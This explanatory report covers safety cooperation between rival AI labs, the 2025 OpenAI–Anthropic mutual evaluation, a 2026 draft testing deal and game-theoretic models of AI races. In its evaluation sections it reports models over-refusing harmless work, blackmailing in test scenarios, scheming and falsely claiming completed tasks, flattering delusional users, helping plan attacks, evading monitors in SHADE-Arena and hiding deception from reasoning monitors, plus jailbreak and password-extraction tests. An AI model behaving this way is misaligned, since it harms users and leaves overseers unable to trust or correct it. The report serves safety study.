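# Why safety collaboration between rival AI labs is hard

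## Kinds of safety cooperation and the access each one needs

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples, and Meta and SpaceXAI compete with them. A model is the trained program behind a product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so a lab that stopped improving its models would drop out of the group within about a year.

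Rival AI labs sell competing products to many of the same customers, and none of them can say with confidence how a new model will behave once the public has it. Safety cooperation covers the ways they might work on this problem together, such as testing each other's models or reporting accidents to one another. Labs have publicly supported the idea. After a first exchange of tests with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) called it critical that labs "continue to hold each other accountable". But labs have cooperated much less than such statements suggest, and when they have tested each other's models, their access has been close to what any paying customer gets.

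### What a safety evaluation does, and why a second lab helps

A safety evaluation tests whether a model behaves dangerously or could help someone do harm. Testers give the model questions or staged situations and study its responses. According to WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), some evaluations measure what a model can do, in hacking or biology for example, while others look for behavior such as lying or taking actions it wasn't assigned. Developers may respond to the results by adding protections to a model with strong biological knowledge or postponing the release of one that lies.

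Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that most of this testing still happens inside the company that built the model. Kumari adds that a short test can mislead because a model may handle a question properly at first, then give harmful information after the user has reframed it several times or slowly changed the context. So the tester has to decide how long a conversation should run, who the pretend user is, what tools the model has and what counts as a failure.

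Those decisions are the main reason a second lab's tests can catch what the developer's own tests miss. Writing for Anthropic, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) point out in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that designing such scenarios involves more choices than any single team can explore. Large comparisons support this to some extent. In work that Anthropic describes, researchers generated over 300,000 scenarios that each forced a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and the researchers also found contradictions in a written specification of how models should behave.

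Internal safety reviewers also have a structural conflict of interest, according to Brundage and colleagues. They work for a company that wants to ship the model they are judging, and they may face pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Outside reviewers can be blunter than internal ones. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report drew on a survey about model use whose sample size and wording made it weak evidence about risk.

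A neutral body such as METR, which sells nothing that competes with Claude, can provide most of what a second opinion offers. A rival lab adds equipment and skill. Before releasing gpt-oss for anyone to download, OpenAI wanted to know the worst that a malicious actor could do by retraining it. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company asked outside assessors to review its methods instead of repeating the experiments, because few organisations apart from the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise to run them.

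There is still little direct evidence that rivals find faults the developer doesn't already know about. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic's tests found in 2025 generally matched problems it was already working on, though some scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, were outside its usual testing.

### Seven forms of cooperation

Mutual testing is only one way rival labs could work together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists seven forms of direct cooperation between labs. The list excludes cooperation through intermediaries such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit for sharing safety and security information. Felstead describes the forms in general terms and does not work out the contracts, so the table's last column is inferred from what each form involves.

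| Form | What the labs do | Felstead's reason for it | What a lab has to hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual testing | Develop safety evaluations and run them on each other's models | Avoids the blind spots of a single lab | Access to a model, at some depth |
| Incident sharing | Tell each other about accidents and near misses | Prevents repeated mistakes | Reports of its own failures |
| Exchange of methods | Swap evaluation metrics and techniques for making models behave as intended | Spreads good techniques and avoids duplicate work | Research know-how |
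| Pooled compute | Share computing infrastructure for safety work | Speeds up testing and supports smaller labs | Time on its machines |
| Joint models | Build models together for use in evaluation | Makes results comparable across labs | Staff time and some training methods |
| Standards | Adopt open technical standards for evaluation and governance | Raises the minimum level of safety | Little that is confidential |
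| Agreed pauses | Stop development when a model breaches a safety threshold | Gives time to investigate and repair | News of its own worst results, and a period of lost progress |

Several of these ideas predate the current products. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) recommended that developers share incidents through collaborative channels and exchange tools for red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weak points. They also raised the question of whether a lab can verify that its competitors will follow best practices and not cut corners to gain an advantage.

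Agreed pauses are the most demanding form. Felstead draws on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which each developer first tests its models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and publishes no related research. The other developers then learn of the discovery so that they can pause too. Standards are among the easier forms. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

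Labs can agree on a standard without giving anyone access to their models. When they test each other's models, how useful the tests are depends on how much access the owner gives the tester.

### Levels of access

Specialists usually divide access into three levels. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), a black-box tester can only send requests and read the results, a grey-box tester gets a limited view of the model's internals, and a white-box tester gets a full view. Cooperation between rivals requires finer distinctions, because most of the bargaining is over different degrees of black-box access.

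The shallowest level of access is the ordinary API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers without seeing the model's internals. Customers get it by accepting the terms of service. Testers can use it to learn how the commercial model behaves, but Charnock and colleagues warn that the protections on a released model can hide how capable it is, and that limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for sound statistics. Findings also may not carry over to consumer products, because ChatGPT, for example, can include instructions and filters that the API lacks.

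The owner exposes only its model's answers here, but a rival can train its own model on those answers to acquire some of the same abilities, a practice called distillation. The tester exposes its test questions, which pass through the owner's computers. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*, the two companies were negotiating an agreement at this level in September 2026, under which each would get API access to the other's commercial models and neither would keep the other's data.

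An API with relaxed safeguards gives testers more access than a standard API. Safeguards are the filters and other protections around a model, and the owner can loosen them for a test. If a tester asks how to make a nerve agent and gets a refusal with every safeguard in place, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some external filters for each other in 2025 for this reason. An owner can also supply a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI gave one to a panel of biology experts, who tried their own scenarios and scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice.

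Sharing a helpful-only model is risky for its owner because someone could misuse it. Charnock and colleagues mention that a malicious evaluator could use the model to prepare a cyberattack, and that notes on how to get round the filters could leak. A competitor could also embarrass the owner by publishing what the model produced without the filters.

The next level of access is to the model's reasoning text. Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and labs often keep the raw text private. A tester who can read it may catch sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), which may not show in the answer. In 2025 this access was one-sided. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning, and found a case where Claude correctly identified a trick to extract a password in its reasoning but then gave out the password anyway. Bowman and colleagues could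 not use any evaluation that relied on private reasoning text. A lab that shares this text gives the tester a record of how its model reached its answers, which is probably better material for distillation than the answers alone.

If a tester gets access to a model before its release, the developer can still change the product in response to the findings. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report that government institutes in the United States and Britain have found safety problems at this stage that developers then fixed before launch. Felstead saw the restriction to public models as a potential shortfall of the 2025 exchange. But a competitor with early access would learn what the next product can do and roughly when to expect it. OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors treat unreleased models and their outputs as confidential, and require assessors to get the company's written approval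 before publishing.

Early testing requires a developer to give up time as well as secrecy. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers seldom get that long. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the Astra model and received four, according to WFAE. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled by miclchen, shows that METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. Developers that give neutral testers so little time seem unlikely to delay a launch while a competitor finishes testing.

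The deepest level of access covers the company's internal records and the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. A tester can then retrain the model to draw out hidden abilities, or examine its internal signals for patterns associated with lying. Charnock and colleagues judge that this access yields the most accurate evaluations, because testers who can only question the model may miss some dangerous capabilities entirely. Records such as training data, internal test results and board minutes let the tester check whether the company's safety claims are true.

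Anyone who copies a model's weights has the product itself. With only the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words, a skilled tester can work out details of its size and architecture. An owner can reduce the danger by letting testers run their analyses remotely, so that the weights never leave its servers. Some developers avoid the problem by publishing weights for anyone to download. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) listed Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as having published the weights of frontier models, whereas OpenAI and Google had published only those of less capable models.

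For closed models, neutral testers have received access approaching this depth. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR their most capable internal models, along with raw reasoning text and non-public information, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October 2026 six METR employees became embedded evaluators at Anthropic, outside testers who work inside the lab with nearly the same access as an employee. They have company hardware and office space but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The following month OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which can see source code, training data and monitoring systems depending on the evaluation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety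 agreement with four firms*.

Even with these arrangements, Anthropic and OpenAI both worried that embedded evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals, according to people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters, whose story ran in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic considers information about its computing resources and training commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The precautions under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Giving this kind of access to a competitor's employee would be even harder.

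The obstacles to deeper cooperation between rivals are the incentives of a race, commercial pressure on safety commitments, competition for researchers, terms of service that bar competing use, fear of leaks and liability, and antitrust law.

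## OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety evaluations on each other's models, and on 27 August they published the results in parallel reports. OpenAI called the exercise the first major one of its kind between labs. It remains the best evidence of how mutual testing works between direct competitors. Early in 2026, lawyers for the two companies worked on a binding agreement to test each other's models again, but accounts differ on what happened to it.

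### How the labs set up the pilot

Each lab ran tests it already used on its own models on the other's models, with few changes. Anthropic tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that write out a chain of thought first. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which can work either way, usually with reasoning switched on. Each lab also ran its tests on its own models for comparison.

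All six models were already publicly available, as Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, wrote that the labs "briefly opened up their closely guarded AI models", which makes them sound unreleased. Both labs worked through the public API, and although they relaxed some external filters, the models' own training to refuse harmful requests stayed in place.

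| | Anthropic testing OpenAI | OpenAI testing Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Access | Public API, some external filters relaxed | Public API, some external filters relaxed |
| Reasoning text | Hidden from the tester | Open to the tester |
| Main subjects | Flattery of users, help with misuse, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Obedience to the right instructions, resistance to manipulation, invented facts, scheming |
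| Main method | An AI agent that improvises long conversations | Prepared prompts with automatic grading, and 13 staged tasks |
| Left out | o3-pro, and any test that needs private reasoning text | Tests built on a type of instruction that Claude does not have |

The most notable omission was o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time. Anthropic left it out because it did not work with the version of the API that Anthropic's tools supported best. Both companies also had newer models by the time the reports came out. OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which was not available during the tests, in early August, and Anthropic had moved on to Claude Opus 4.1.

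The labs showed each other their results before publishing, to reduce the chance of a serious misunderstanding about how either company's models work. Bowman and colleagues thank Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behavior, for helping to arrange the exercise.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Most of Anthropic's evidence came from an automated auditor. A helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 invented a situation and played the user, while the model under test responded. Another copy of Claude Opus 4 then scored the transcript, in nearly all cases without being told which model had produced it. The results are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones of 80 turns. They can show which of two models did better, but the absolute numbers mean little because they depend heavily on which topics Anthropic's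 250 starting prompts covered.

Bowman and colleagues concluded that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned, and that o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as Anthropic's models. The clearest weakness was that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with plainly harmful requests. In these tests, the auditor wrote a system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation) that encouraged the model to comply. The two models then gave detailed help with tasks such as planning attacks and developing spyware, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 also gave some harmful help, but it cooperated less fully and needed more elaborate pretexts. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

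A second audit gave a slightly different ranking. Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 4 only to look for worrying behavior and let it choose its own approach. It ran 50 sessions with each model, each about 100 turns long. OpenAI's models were again somewhat easier to misuse, but this time o3 did no better than the Claude models. So o3's good result in the first audit depended at least partly on the auditor's method.

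o3 was also sometimes too cautious. In the extreme scenarios of the first audit, it refused harmless requests in about 4% of transcripts, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. In one case, o3 was acting as a cybersecurity assistant and refused routine tasks such as reviewing a requirements document.

Every model from both companies except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Bowman and colleagues measured it with the judge's average scores, so there is no simple percentage to compare. The more serious cases involved simulated users who seemed to be losing touch with reality. A model would usually begin by questioning the user's beliefs and suggesting professional help, then become encouraging after the user ignored the advice for a few turns. This happened most with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Even o3 did it in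 one conversation, where a cancer patient accused an oncologist of deliberate poisoning and the story grew to include several murders and organized crime. The model gave detailed advice on documenting the evidence and never suggested that the patient might be unwell.

All the models also occasionally reported wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to, and Claude Opus 4 did so slightly more often than the rest. In one scenario, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and emailed reporters about executives who favored luxury hotels over slums. But the auditor had just shown it a file of press contacts, which Bowman and colleagues themselves call somewhat gratuitous. Results like this show that a model can behave in a certain way, but are very little help in estimating how often it would.

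The same caution applies to scenarios that Anthropic's staff wrote by hand, in which a model has a motive and an opportunity to blackmail someone. In these, o3 chose blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those for the others.

Anthropic's last major test, SHADE-Arena, measured whether a model could carry out a harmful side task during ordinary work without detection by a monitoring model. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, so they posed the greater risk on this test. Anthropic attributed most of the difference to the Claude models' general competence with Anthropic's own test equipment, and judged every model's success rate too low for acute concern.

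### What OpenAI found in Claude

Claude did best on what OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy, which puts built-in rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's requests. One test put a password in the model's hidden instructions and had a simulated user try to extract it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. On a harder version with secret phrases, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini. They also beat o3 in longer conversations where the user kept pushing against the developer's instructions.

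OpenAI tested how well each model resisted jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. It put 60 forbidden questions to each model in roughly 20 variations, or about 1,200 attempts, and scored each model on the tenth of attempts that produced the most harmful answers. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's researchers reread many of the failures and concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker than the other four models, even after allowing for such mistakes.

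In a milder test, the model had to act as a math tutor and keep the answer from a student who tried to extract it. Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Claude Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. OpenAI's reasoning models did very well. When OpenAI used a developer message, an instruction type that Claude lacks, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75.

The two companies' models differed most on hallucination, the invention of false facts. OpenAI asked the models factual questions without letting them search the web. In some tests, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. In a quiz of short factual questions, OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer, while both Claude models declined about a third of the history questions. On music, Claude Opus 4 declined 62% and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 81%. When they did answer a music question, Opus was right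 half the time and Sonnet a quarter of the time.

OpenAI's models therefore gave more correct answers and many more wrong ones. In a separate test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses as the Claude models but also hallucinated more. OpenAI reports that o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers in the short quiz, which suggests that the companies' models differed mainly in how often they guessed. OpenAI criticized the refusals for limiting usefulness, though someone who needs reliable facts might prefer them. The 70% figure also matters less in practice than it suggests, because models that can search the web get nearly all such questions right.

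OpenAI's final set of tests looked for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it answers to. OpenAI had built 13 staged tasks with Apollo Research and ran each one 100 times. In one, the model could get access to a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and the test checked whether it kept the promise. Another gave the model an impossible programming job to see whether it would falsely report that it had finished. On average, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least, while Claude Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini schemed more. Overall, there was almost no difference between the two companies' models.

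OpenAI noticed that when o3 planned to lie, it typically wrote this openly in its reasoning text, while Claude Opus 4 often did much the same thing without using any wording associated with deception. Some developers hope to catch misbehaving models by monitoring their reasoning text, and this difference suggests that such monitoring could miss some deception. But the evidence is a small number of examples from highly artificial tasks, and some of the models wrote in their reasoning that they suspected a test.

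OpenAI concluded that reasoning models tended to perform best. Its own data supported this only loosely, since reasoning made Claude Opus 4 scheme more and a model without reasoning ranked near the top in the tutor test.

### Tests made for someone else's models

Both labs declined to rank the models precisely, and the details of the tests support that decision. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software it had designed for Claude. OpenAI's API has a dedicated mechanism for models to use tools, such as running a command or opening a file, but for the main audit Anthropic had the models type their tool requests into the conversation as text. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, most often by writing that they would use a tool and then ending their turn without using it.

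Anthropic's software also could not carry a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next, which probably hurt o3 and o4-mini most because they reason at every turn. In a sabotage test, this handicap makes a model look safer because it fails at the harmful task along with everything else. Anthropic believes the tool errors did not substantially affect its findings on misuse and sycophancy. It did not publish figures on strategic deception or self-preservation from the main audit because the auditor often failed to set up the scenarios as intended and the judge failed to track what the models had done.

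The comparison was also uneven because Anthropic ran the Claude models without their reasoning mode in its main audit, while o3 and o4-mini always reason. This difference may explain some of o3's advantage.

OpenAI's tests were biased in Claude's favor. Human testers had written many of the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models until something worked, and OpenAI then gave Claude those prompts unchanged. An attack chosen because it worked on GPT-4o is not especially likely to work on Claude, and Claude may have weaknesses that OpenAI didn't look for. Almost all the scheming tasks also came from attempts to trip up OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios similarly targeted known problems with Claude.

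If a model passes a test that its rival built around other models' faults, that is weak evidence of safety. A failure is more informative, because the test was not designed to target that model.

Automatic grading also favored the lab running the tests. OpenAI's grader made errors on every model but more often on Claude, because it tended to misgrade answers that redirected the user instead of refusing bluntly. Anthropic's judge was itself a Claude model. Hiding the models' names prevents a judge from favoring a model by name, but this one could still give higher scores to responses that resemble its own. OpenAI discovered its grader's errors only because people read the transcripts, so any future arrangement would need to allow that check.

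### Whether the labs could do it again

The pilot showed that two direct competitors can test each other's models, share the results and publish unflattering findings within about two months of finishing the tests. They did so even though Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude that summer in a dispute over its terms of service.

The labs differed on how much work the testing took. OpenAI found the evaluations straightforward to run and thought that more standardized test software would make them easier to repeat. It said independent evaluators, such as the government institutes in the United States and Britain, could be especially valuable in this area. At Anthropic, Bowman and colleagues wrote that such coordination takes a lot of logistical work and often benefits from expertise in models the testers don't know well. They expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing.

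These two assessments conflict less than they seem to. Sending prompts to another company's API takes little work, but finding out whether a bad score reflects the model or the test setup takes much more, as the tool errors in 6% of transcripts showed.

Anthropic's preferred alternative was to publish its tests so that anyone could run them, and it was already releasing several, including SHADE-Arena. Publishing them requires no agreement between rivals and reaches far more testers. But it loses part of the pilot's value, because a lab that runs a published test on its own model is judging itself again, and a developer can train a model to pass a test once it is public.

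Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that such cooperation between labs matters more as AI enters a "consequential" stage of development, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. TechBriefly (2025) reports that Zaremba and Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who co-wrote the company's report, hoped to test future models and cover more subjects, and that other labs would take up the practice.

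The pilot provides much less evidence about whether mutual testing would work when a launch depends on it. Customers had been using these models for some time, which Bowman and colleagues found somewhat reassuring because any major surprise would probably have come to light already. If Anthropic had found a severe fault in o3, OpenAI would have had to fix a product already on sale. Neither company had to decide whether to delay a new model on a competitor's advice, or whether to trust that the advice was motivated by safety.

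The findings were also fairly comfortable for both labs. Each found faults in the other's models but similar faults in its own, and Anthropic praised o3. No one knows whether the arrangement would have survived if one lab had concluded that the other's best model was dangerous and wanted to publish that conclusion.

There is also no good way to tell whether the exercise made any model safer. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.1 did significantly better than Opus 4 on misuse and moderately better on sycophancy, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5 improved in both areas. But both labs were already working on these problems, and the new models came out too soon after the tests for the results to have influenced their training much. To measure the effect, the labs would need to record which faults the developer hadn't known about, what it changed in response, and whether the faults then disappeared.

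### The draft agreement of 2026

On 21 September 2026, The Information published *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. According to the fullest summary of the report, South Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, the companies and their lawyers were working early in 2026 to complete a legally binding agreement to search each other's models for weaknesses and hidden dangers. Both companies declined to comment. The account appears to rest on one person with knowledge of the talks, according to a Taiwanese summary, 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*.

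The known terms are modest. Each lab would get API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and neither could retain the other's data. This is close to the access the labs had in 2025. None of the summaries mentions relaxed filters or private reasoning text. If the draft didn't include relaxed filters, the new tests could have been shallower than the pilot.

The main additions were legal force and the rule on data. A contract could give each side a right to continue testing even when relations between the companies were poor, which a voluntary exercise cannot do. The data rule would ease fears that a tester might use the other model's answers for distillation, but it could also hinder good testing, depending on what counts as data. In 2025 OpenAI found its grader's mistakes by rereading transcripts, and Anthropic published excerpts so readers could judge its claims.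 Neither would be possible if testers had to delete the other model's answers straight away.

Accounts of what happened to the draft conflict. Mint and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems* both reported that the companies were negotiating, and Rai's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* added that details might change as negotiations continued. But three days after the original story, Ehsan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* reported that the plan had reached the contract stage and then "was abandoned for unknown reasons".

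The version in which the talks are still going on is probably a misreading. The Information used the past tense in its headline and placed the idea in "the recent past", and both the Korean and the Taiwanese summaries date the discussions to earlier in the year. A Chinese news flash, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, has a headline about current talks above a text that puts them months earlier. The timing may have added to the confusion, because on 15 September, less than a week before the story broke, OpenAI had said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

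The claim that the companies abandoned the plan is also weakly supported. Ehsan took it from a podcast, The AI Daily Brief, which was summarizing other reporting. SBS is more cautious, saying the source did not make clear whether the companies had completed the agreement before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into some of OpenAI's own. The companies may have signed something and kept it quiet, though "neared" suggests they did not. Ehsan suggests that lawyers may have balked at the competitive and legal risks, but offers this as analysis and has no source inside either company.

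The best-supported account is therefore that the two labs ran a successful pilot in mid-2025 and had a nearly finished contract in early 2026. What happened next is unknown. The break-in at Hugging Face came after the contract was drafted, so it cannot have prompted the plan. It may have interrupted the plan, since OpenAI began a full review of its safety strategy afterwards, but no one has reported that it did.

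By the time the draft became public, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI had made a more ambitious proposal. In mid-September he called for the leading developers to test one another's models as soon as possible. His list included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies, according to Swissinfo's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente*. He wanted the tests to take place before release, as 李 reports in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, and suggested that companies could audit the logs of each test to catch a rival trying to copy the model. The draft between OpenAI and Anthropic covered only those two companies and only products already on sale, yet lawyers spent months on it without a known result.

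Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had by then backed a different proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place independent evaluators inside each company. That plan moved quickly, and both companies had arrangements with METR by November. By early December there was still no report that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed an agreement to test each other's models.

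## Models of racing and when rivals cooperate

Rival labs cooperate less on safety than they say they should. Economists and AI researchers commonly explain this by saying that every company would prefer a safer industry, but none wants to fall behind to make it safer. Several of them have built mathematical models of this explanation, which help show when it holds and when rivals can cooperate anyway.

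### A race in which safety costs speed

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

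A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by setting its own safety just below *s* − *D*. Winning is worth about *s* − *D* to the laggard, because that is the chance that its own AI is safe. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. So the laggard gains by undercutting when *s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. To stay in front, the leader has to lower its safety to *D*/*e*. If *D*/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can choose complete safety and still stay in front.

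With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With enmity of 0.5, safety falls only to 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. At that point the laggard gains nothing by undercutting the leader, because it would have to drop its own safety to 0.2 to win, for an expected payoff of 0.2, and it already expects 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from the leader's victory.

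Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without writing out the comparison of payoffs. When enmity is below 1, their formula gives the safest of several possible outcomes. In the earlier case with enmity of 0.5, suppose the leader is at 0.3, the laggard is at 0.1, and the leader wins ties. The leader can't add precautions without losing the race. The laggard has no reason to cut further, because winning at just under 0.1 is worth less than the 0.15 it gets from the leader's victory. The teams could therefore remain with the leader anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4.

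Felstead cites the effect of enmity as a reason for labs to work together, arguing that collaboration can make them less hostile. In the model, less hostile teams do take fewer risks, but enmity is fixed, so the model can't show whether joint work would reduce it.

### When knowing about a rival raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can take more risks when they know more about each other. They assumed that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. The higher the maximum, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team can gain by skipping precautions. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

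| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row, a completely ignorant team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a 10% chance of disaster, which cancels the gain. Once two teams learn that they are only 0.2 apart, the team behind can go from certain to lose to certain to win by cutting its safety by slightly more than 0.2. Learning that they are far apart would let the leader take fewer risks, but these teams were already completely safe, so the information can only increase the risk.

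In the bottom row, however, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge, because a team that knows only its own capability has to guard against a close rival even when there isn't one. More competitors usually increase the danger. With the top row's settings and full knowledge, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that even the smallest lead always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states that compete to build a dangerous military technology. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may cut corners when they learn they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter a lot. If luck also affects who wins, a team gains less from a small cut in safety, and openness looks better than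 it did in the 2013 model.

Armstrong's teams also choose only once, whereas labs can watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to improve their technology, while safety research advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

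If this risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing can't last, because a firm does better by slowing down for a while even when its rival is determined to race. At intermediate levels, racing and "pacing" (advancing no faster than safety research) are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

The obstacle to cooperation can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and both firms would be better off pacing. Suppose the leader slows down until its rival catches up and then races again, while the rival never slows. The leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. That 1.5% loss is enough to make it race.

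Pacing can last when each firm knows that its rival will notice if it speeds up and will start racing in response. This threat is weaker when a firm can keep its newest models internal and build a lead before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR's could help by revealing progress before release. Mutual testing like that tried by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 wouldn't do this, because it covered only products already on sale.

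Fudenberg and Koh's result is therefore nearly the opposite of the 2013 result. In the 2013 model, a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting its precautions, whereas a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also match its rival's restraint.

Some other recent models are less hopeful about what happens when the danger is high. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people), and its players race however large the catastrophe would be. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that when there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose on average from reaching AGI. Dziuda's explanation, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed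 over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

### The conditions for cooperation

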